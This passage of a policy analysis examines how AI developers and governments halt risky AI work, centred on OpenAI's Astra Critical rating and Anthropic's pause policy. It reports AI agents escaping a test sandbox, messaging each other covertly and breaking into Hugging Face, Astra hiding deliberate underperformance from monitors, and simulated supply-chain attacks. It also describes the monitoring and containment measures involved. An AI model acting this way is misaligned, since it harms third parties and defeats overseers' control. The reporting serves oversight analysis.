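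The critics mainly worry that scientists will avoid useful research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told *Science*, as cited by 虎嗅网, that the policy should not make the consequences of doing research seem so worrying that they outweigh its public-health benefits. He argued for spending on safe facilities and training instead in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gronvall adds that scientists often cannot predict a result, which is why they do the experiment. Her point applies especially to a penalty for failing to recognise a danger.

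A simple calculation shows when the penalty should work. Suppose a scientist has a worrying result and thinks only of the laboratory's funding. Reporting it costs H months of work. If the scientist stays silent, there is a chance d that officials will find out, and a chance q that they will then judge the research to be DGOF and impose a penalty worth P months. Silence costs d × q × P on average, so reporting is the better choice only if

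d > H / (q × P)

With the maximum penalty of 60 months, the chance of discovery has to be at least this high:

| Result | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous (q = 90%) | Six-month halt | 11% |
| Clearly dangerous (q = 90%) | Loss of a grant with two years left | 44% |
| Doubtful (q = 20%) | Six-month halt | 50% |
| Doubtful (q = 20%) | One-month halt | 8% |

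Most scientists are not this calculating, and many would report a dangerous virus regardless of the consequences to themselves. But the calculation suggests that a long halt can offset much of the effect of a heavy penalty, especially when results are doubtful and an early report is most useful. Cutting a halt from six months to one encourages reporting as much as making the penalty six times as large. The 2026 policy sets the penalty but does not specify how long a halt lasts.

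The calculation also assumes that the scientist has recognised the problem. The threat may encourage people to look harder for problems, or it may discourage them from running the extra test that would reveal one. Someone who realises in June that a result from March was dangerous is in an especially awkward position, because reporting it means admitting they missed the danger for three months.

US aviation handles a similar problem differently. Pilots who break a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator if they report the incident within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The comparison is imperfect because one unreported virus could do far more harm than most flying errors, but that potential harm is also a reason to encourage reporting.

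NIH could adopt a version of this without changing the policy, because the policy says only that failing to recognise DGOF "may" lead to penalties. Its guidance could count the 24 hours from when the scientist recognises the danger, not when the result appears, and protect those who promptly report an honest mistake. It could keep the five-year bar for people who hid a result or deliberately avoided finding one.

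## OpenAI's Astra: a model that crossed a risk threshold during development

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rule for halting work on a model that had become too dangerous. Its unreleased model Astra had done so well on hacking tests that the company could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity ability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI paused part of Astra's development and tightened its controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

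OpenAI was already tightening its controls when the test results came in. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, during a safety test. The break-in and the test results both led to pauses, and because these overlapped, it is easy to confuse which event stopped which work.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by giving them flawed software to exploit in an environment cut off from the internet. It switches off many of the safeguards it uses in public products, since refusals would hide what the models can do. In July, models taking one of these tests escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers.

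According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that OpenAI had rated High. Many agents running on the research model were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages, then shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. Many carried on with the attack, which did nothing for their scores, because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found the answers.

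OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem. One of its teams saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Staff repaired the damage and restarted the tests. By 11 July the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI linked the alarm to the intrusion on 20 July and announced its part the next day, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

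OpenAI's rule for halting development could not have prevented this, because it applies only at the Critical level, and Astra was the first model the company placed there. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already listed, under the lower High level, the danger that models able to bypass isolation or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI had left its public safeguards off during the original test. After the incident, it tested them against a similar situation and concluded that they would have stopped the attack. The weak point was therefore how OpenAI contained its tests, and a more accurate rating would not have fixed that.

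### From the first doubt to the release

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and promised tests by government agencies and safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the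 delay, which suggests the government had not ordered it (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, though it did not give the dates, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

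OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Part of the evidence came from tests in which its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised without offering ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, Astra first got through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it got through after another 12 hours. Astra defeated the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

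In the statement confirming the rating, OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubts. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated Astra Critical while still looking for adequate safeguards, which affects whether it followed its own rule.

### Which event stopped which work

| Work | What OpenAI did | Main cause |
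|---|---|---|
| The research model behind the incident | Deactivated and encrypted it, and cut off researchers' access | Incident |
| Runs of advanced models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Stopped them at once, then reviewed them one by one | Incident |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some of Astra's | Paused it for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale | Incident |
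| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Paused it until it did | Rating |
| Astra work that met them | Let it continue under monitoring | Rating |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | Held it until 28 August | Both |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Was still holding them on 1 September | Unclear |

The reason for the two-week pause is the hardest to determine. In its August statement, OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But on 1 September it said that the pause followed the incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure. If the pause began when OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on 20 July, it ended around 3 August, before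 the company had announced any doubt about Astra. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats a model that may be Critical.

Both events probably contributed to the hold on the largest run. OpenAI wanted a more secure training environment after July. It also described the larger runs it held back as training for future versions of Astra, so doubts about Astra applied directly to them. Because those runs were for future versions, the hold probably did not delay the version OpenAI released in September. The hold lasted at least ten days, but OpenAI has not said when it began.

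### How work qualified to resume

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or tools with a route to the internet. It soon allowed code to run again in a more limited and secure way, and staff then reviewed each workload (a training run, test or other computing job) separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

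Over the following weeks, OpenAI wrote more general requirements. Work that runs model-written code needs stronger isolation, and a single breach should not give access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI uses its own models to test these barriers with simulated attacks. The strictest requirements apply to all work involving Astra and all other cybersecurity work.

Work that fell short had to wait until staff moved it to a more secure environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which is sensible because that research helps show whether the rest can safely resume. On 18 August "a significant number" of workloads were still paused. OpenAI did not say how many, or what share of Astra's development they made up.

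Another condition was broader monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the runs it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Automated systems look for activity such as unauthorised access or data theft, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding it. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

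If both targets are met, a run the system catches should stop within about an hour. In July, OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the agents began running code at Hugging Face. The new procedure also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run.

OpenAI also required Astra models to pass an alignment test before its staff could use them, and restricted that use at first. For the largest run, it wanted evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved well and the safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted the run after putting its new requirements in place, but did not publish a pass mark or the results it had accepted. A rival company or a regulator could copy the list of precautions but could not tell how much evidence OpenAI had considered enough.

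The main quantified overhead is monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. If everything were monitored on a fixed computing budget, about 83% (1/1.2) would be left for the work itself. Unlike the delay from a pause, this overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does. OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its systems, but gave no figure.

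### Did a partial pause satisfy the rule?

One line in the framework's table of risks requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The 2025 framework referred to standards for the High level but left the Critical ones for later. In August 2026, the company therefore had to write the standards that would end a halt while also deciding whether the halt had begun.

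Taken literally, the line requires OpenAI only to specify standards, not to meet them. Other passages require additional safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. For models that have reached it, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but these passages do not require OpenAI to stop development.

Whether the partial pause complied depends on when the duty to halt began and what ended it:

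| The halt begins when | The halt ends when | Did OpenAI comply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms the Critical level | It has written the standards | Yes, if its requirements on 1 September count as the standards |
| OpenAI cannot rule the level out | It has written the standards | Doubtful, because some Astra training went on while it was still developing them |
| OpenAI cannot rule the level out | All Astra work meets the standards | No |
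| OpenAI cannot rule the level out | Each workload meets the standards, one at a time | Largely, as far as outsiders can tell |

OpenAI's conduct fits the last row best, although its August and September statements did not discuss what "halt" means. Its public reasoning was that smaller runs would supply the evidence it needed before a larger one. There are two other good arguments for sorting work this way. First, OpenAI could not have confirmed the rating without running Astra, so a ban on all use would have left the rating unconfirmed. Second, the July break-in happened during a test, so a company that halted all training but kept testing as before would have followed the word "development" closely without addressing that risk. OpenAI's approach covers any job with access to something it could damage.

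Fortune interpreted the framework more strictly, describing it as having committed OpenAI to pausing model development once a model reached the threshold, so that the company had time to work out further safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written before Astra, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked. The Astra case supports this criticism, since OpenAI decided for itself how much assurance was enough and did not publish the level.

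The need to test Astra does not justify continuing to train it. OpenAI could have frozen the model's training and gone on testing the existing version in isolation. A partial halt also protects people only if the isolation works, and OpenAI's had failed a month earlier. Freezing all Astra training from 7 to 28 August would have cost three weeks. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that leading models can handle grows by about 14% in that time, which is a modest price if the danger was real. (The price would be higher if security firms urgently needed Astra to find flaws before attackers did, as OpenAI believes they need such models.)

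OpenAI did less than it had promised if "halt further development" has its ordinary meaning, unless the promise applied only once it had confirmed the rating. The wording allows that interpretation, but a company could use it to avoid ever halting, by confirming a rating only when its safeguards were ready. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the confirmation for this reason. It announced its doubts within a day and acted on them immediately, which is better than waiting for proof.

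### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the Hugging Face incident, and they published a 91-page review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the review to the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents' first known message dates from 12 May, and their activity inside OpenAI's network continued until 19 July, so the review covered about one week out of ten. That week included the break-in, but the review left out the earlier weeks, when OpenAI might have prevented it.

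Two other testers provided evidence on the Critical rating, and the first gave it only partial support. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware before the release. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains at most levels of difficulty, with the share solved rising from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

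That last result seems to conflict with a threshold defined by attacks on "hardened" systems. OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra defeat the defences of a hardened browser and operating system, so the two testers may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once, which could explain part of the difference between their results. The framework does not define how hardened a target must be or how many systems count as "many". A stricter reader could have rated Astra High on the same evidence, but OpenAI took the more cautious view.

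Stronger support came in December, almost three months after the release. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra, the model released in September, broke into the network without human help in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The results mostly concern the second condition for the Critical level, which covers complete attacks planned from a general goal.

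Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three limits of the test. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing safeguards matter for judging how dangerous the public version is, but not for decisions about development, because the developer needs to know what the model can do without safeguards. The lack of defenders and the head start weaken the result somewhat for both purposes.

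Outsiders learned less about whether the safeguards would work. Before the release, the institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as better control over what it writes in its reasoning. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could actually evade a monitor. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to perform badly on purpose and hide it, their monitors usually missed it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this. Monitors that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better in some other tests, including one in which Astra attacked a decoy system as instructed.

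A model's willingness to misbehave matters as much as its ability to hide. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack nearby systems instead of solving its task in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. However, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra created fake identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects in tests by the AI Security Institute. The 0% and 29.2% figures come from different situations, so they do not contradict each other, but the zero offers little reassurance. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

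In its August and September statements, OpenAI did not describe any outside check of the controls that let it resume training. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outside testers helped establish how capable Astra was, but OpenAI relied on its judgement of its own work when it decided that it was safe to continue.

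### The promised revision

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it planned another update before any of its models reached the Critical level. It did not publish one in time, and it confirmed Astra's rating under the 2025 text. In August it again promised to revise the framework, this time to cover training as well as release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was under way.

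By early December the new version had apparently still not appeared. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, before either event, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. But OpenAI (2026) says the older document is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

A useful revision of the framework would specify whether doubt is enough to start a halt, whether a halt covers tests as well as training, and what evidence is enough to end it. OpenAI may need these answers outside cybersecurity too, because the framework has almost the same halt rule for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that improves itself. In the system card, OpenAI reported that it was beginning to prepare for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology.

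## Who can reclassify or stop an AI project

OpenAI itself judged Astra dangerous and decided which work to pause and when it could resume. The US now has a national board that reviews risky biology projects, though it only advises. AI has no such board, but several other bodies can act once a project is under way. Their usefulness depends on what they can see, what they can order, how fast they can act and whether they benefit if the project continues.

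| Who | What they can see | What they can order | How fast | Do they gain if the project continues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's leaders | Whatever staff notice and pass on | Any halt, including to training | Hours | Yes |
| An EU country's sandbox authority | Projects that developers have entered | An end to the tests | No fixed time | Slightly, because it wants the scheme to succeed |
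| The European Commission | Notifications, documents and its own tests | New safeguards, or withdrawal from the EU market | Probably months | Not directly |
| California | Risk summaries, incident reports and staff complaints | Nothing directly, but it can sue for fines | Up to 15 days to hear of most incidents, then a court case | Indirectly, through jobs and taxes |
| The US executive branch | What companies show it, and its own tests | In June 2026, an end to foreigners' access | About a day | Partly, because it wants US companies to lead |
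| Outside evaluators | What the company lets them see | Nothing | Weeks | Some need the company's goodwill |
| Staff | Often a great deal | Nothing, unless they run the work | Hours | Usually, through pay and shares |

A company's leaders have the most information about a project and the most power over it, but also the strongest interest in continuing it. One remedy is for them to promise in advance to stop if the risk becomes too high. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023.

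### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, points out that this promise always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

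Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 and gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, while a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by then newer models had replaced the ones it studied. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

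Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put rough numbers on this. Suppose things go well with 80% probability if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. Stopping for good is then a bad bet. A temporary pause is harder to judge. If it would raise Anthropic's own chance of success to 90%, but a rival gets there first with probability r, the chance of a good outcome is

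0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.6 × r

This is higher than 80% only if r is below one third. With these invented numbers, a delay of a few weeks would probably be worthwhile, but a pause of several years would not.

Because the company supplies the numbers, each leading developer can believe that it is the most careful one. Then none of them pauses, even though all of them might prefer that they all did.

### What the policy requires now

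Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it only recommends, for the industry as a whole, security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

The company publishes its reasoning in place of the promise to pause. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what happens to the models. Normally, they only afterwards inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must also give their approval if the case for going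 ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so their criticism may appear five weeks after the board has seen the report. They cannot block anything. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, so review should be compulsory for its next significantly redacted report, unless it argues that no single model has crossed the threshold.

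The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals on which the company grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished one of these goals, an automated way to find gaps in its safeguards, almost three months early.

The company does still promise to delay a model in some circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
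|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or has lost its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | To match their overall level of safety, and delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
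| Anything else | Nothing specific, though it says it would strongly consider a pause |

The first promise will rarely apply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay calling for a slower pace across the industry, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise depends on what rivals do, so one careless competitor is enough to void it.

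### Did Anthropic drop the promise when it began to bind?

Critics object that Anthropic gave up its promise just as it was becoming hard to keep, and the dates support this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to rule out having crossed the lower of its two research thresholds. Crossing it would have required the company to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy removed both the threshold and that requirement.

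The new policy kept a version of the higher threshold, and Anthropic said in November that it had met it. Under the old policy, the company would probably have needed much stronger security by then, or had to pause or use the exception. The promise would therefore have begun to bind Anthropic less than nine months after the company dropped it.

None of this shows that Anthropic acted in bad faith, and it explained the change openly. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later saw more merit in it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. They also note that a heavy penalty for crossing a threshold gives a company a reason not to admit crossing it. US biologists face a similar problem when reporting a worrying result would bring a long halt to their work.

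But the old promise was useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to carry it out. Breaking it would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will probably draw less attention if it admits to high risk in a Risk Report and proceeds anyway. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. The critics seem right that something valuable was lost, although it also seems true, as Anthropic says, that a single company could not have sustained it for long.

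### The six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No rule required the delay, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if progress on safety is too slow by January.

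At the rate of progress METR most recently reported, the time horizon of leading models grows by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The reassignment may set the company back more than the delay.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports another change, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. This wait is a mid-project check because it leaves time for roughly one round of tests like METR's before the model can influence later ones.

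Sceptics on the forum LessWrong asked whether the delay was genuine. Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models, in which case it would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. An outsider would need the company's training schedule to check this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came as AI safety advocates were increasingly criticising the company, which gave it a reason to look careful.

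Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is limited evidence, but it weakens the claim that shareholders will never tolerate a short delay.

### What the EU can suspend

The EU AI Act explicitly lets national authorities stop a project partway through, but mainly when the developer has volunteered for supervision. Developers do this by joining a regulatory sandbox, where they test a new AI system under a plan agreed with a national authority. Under Article 57, the developer must reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that emerges during the project. If the risk can't be reduced enough, the authority may temporarily or permanently suspend the tests or the developer's participation, and must report any suspension to the Commission's AI Office.

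The sandbox is the closest equivalent to supervised development in biology. The authority sees the work as it happens and can act if something unexpected occurs. Developers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith also escape fines under the Act, although they remain liable for damage, so reporting a problem is less risky than it would be outside the sandbox. Its weakness is that developers with dangerous projects don't have to apply. Sandboxes mostly suit companies that want advice on a particular product, and the largest general-purpose models are usually developed outside them.

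For those models, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's powers are strong once a model is on the EU market and weak before that. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, so the Commission may learn of a project early, but it has no clear power to halt the training. The gap is smaller for a model already on the market, because the Commission's guidelines treat the original developer's later training as part of the same model. If Astra had been in training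 in Europe, the Commission could probably have asked questions in August and kept the model off the market in September, but it probably could not have stopped the work in between.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state cannot order anyone to stop training or withdraw a model.

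The law makes it a violation for a company to break its own published framework, with a fine of up to $1 million. A promise to halt could therefore become enforceable if the company keeps it in the framework. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI also each keep a separate document for legal compliance, which makes it less clear whether the promises in their better-known policies are covered by the law. The fine is also small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares in November.

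New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The bill legislators first passed would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor left out this ban.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Can it stop work before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the largest models | Yes, since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 | No |
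| The Commission's powers to enforce them | Yes, since August 2026 | Not clearly |
| EU sandbox suspension | Yes, in countries that have opened a sandbox | Yes, for projects inside it |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No |

A future federal law could override state laws. Amodei wants any such law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. But he doubts much of Anthropic's wider strategy, because a company that races to stay ahead also pushes its rivals to go faster.

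### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fastest government intervention so far used a law written for another purpose. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 publicly on 9 June 2026. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House two days later that users could get around the model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and a person familiar with its discussions said the government had asked for its views. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

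When that failed, the Commerce Department used national security export controls. By Anthropic's account, the directive of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. (US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner within the United States as an export.) Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive did not require a general shutdown.

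An unnamed official said Anthropic had handled the weaknesses recklessly and damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to be lifted, arguing that the restrictions could help America's adversaries. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would start restoring access the next day, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

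The directive worked reasonably well as an emergency measure but poorly as a way of overseeing development. The government acted within days of the release, and if it was wrong, the main harm was 19 days without two products. But the directive covered who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to stop training them, although losing access for foreign staff could have disrupted that work. It also came after Fable 5 had been available for three days to anyone who wanted to misuse it. And no published rule specified which weakness would lead to the same treatment for other developers or what would end it.

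Legal commentators mostly criticised the method. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took the episode as further evidence that the United States needs more stable regulation. Four days before the directive, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the administration's approach to AI relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking.

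### The voluntary framework

Heath was writing about an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It called for a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes a 30-day review window and calls the order a scaled-back version of a draft the president rejected in May. The order states that it creates no licence or permit requirement.

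Three agencies had 60 days to design the framework and a classified set of tests for deciding which models it covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Fable 5 came out a week after the order was signed, before that deadline. The tests concern cyber capabilities, so a model that became dangerous in biology might not be covered. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train to them, but also harder to know in advance when a project will be covered.

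By mid-October the government had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and lists basic facts that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether companies may still share them with other governments. The label seems fair, because a company that has seen the Commerce Department block a rival's product is unlikely to treat the government's advice as optional.

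The government also wants the technology for itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Officials who see AI this way have reason both to restrict a dangerous model and to want it finished quickly.

In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its message to the companies as carrying on and policing themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Until it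 does, the accord gives the government no new power to halt a project.

### Models that already exist

Stopping a project does not remove the model it has already produced. What an overseer can still do depends on who holds the weights:

- **Only the developer has them, and nobody is using the model.** The developer can encrypt or delete them, as OpenAI encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.
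- **Customers use the model over the internet.** The developer can cut them off within hours, as Anthropic did in June, and restore access later. It cannot take back what users have already done with the model, or outputs that a rival has saved to train its own.
- **The weights are public.** Hosting sites can remove them and the developer can withdraw the licence, but neither step deletes the copies that people have downloaded.

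An EU order to recall a model with published weights would therefore have little effect on anyone determined to keep it. The last good time to reclassify such a model is before publication, which is a strong reason to test it as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, by estimating what capabilities others could add to it.

Theft of a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, because the company cannot recall stolen copies. Anthropic's stated reasons for its delay make sense given this risk. If a company cannot protect a model's weights, its power to withdraw the model is less secure than it looks, and it should fix this before training.

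A developer that withdraws a model from the public can still use it internally. Internal use may be the larger risk when the model can speed up AI research, because its successors could be more dangerous and nobody outside the company would see them. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models for this reason, and California asks for summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither gives an outsider the power to stop the work.

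### Warnings from staff and evaluators

Staff often see a problem first. One of OpenAI's teams noticed odd behaviour in the company's agents in May, weeks before its leaders understood it. Anthropic's policy now lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and forbids retaliation. At least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees can read each Risk Report without redactions, which makes it harder for the company to mislead the public unnoticed. These rules are sensible, but the company itself runs the reporting channel and investigates what staff report.

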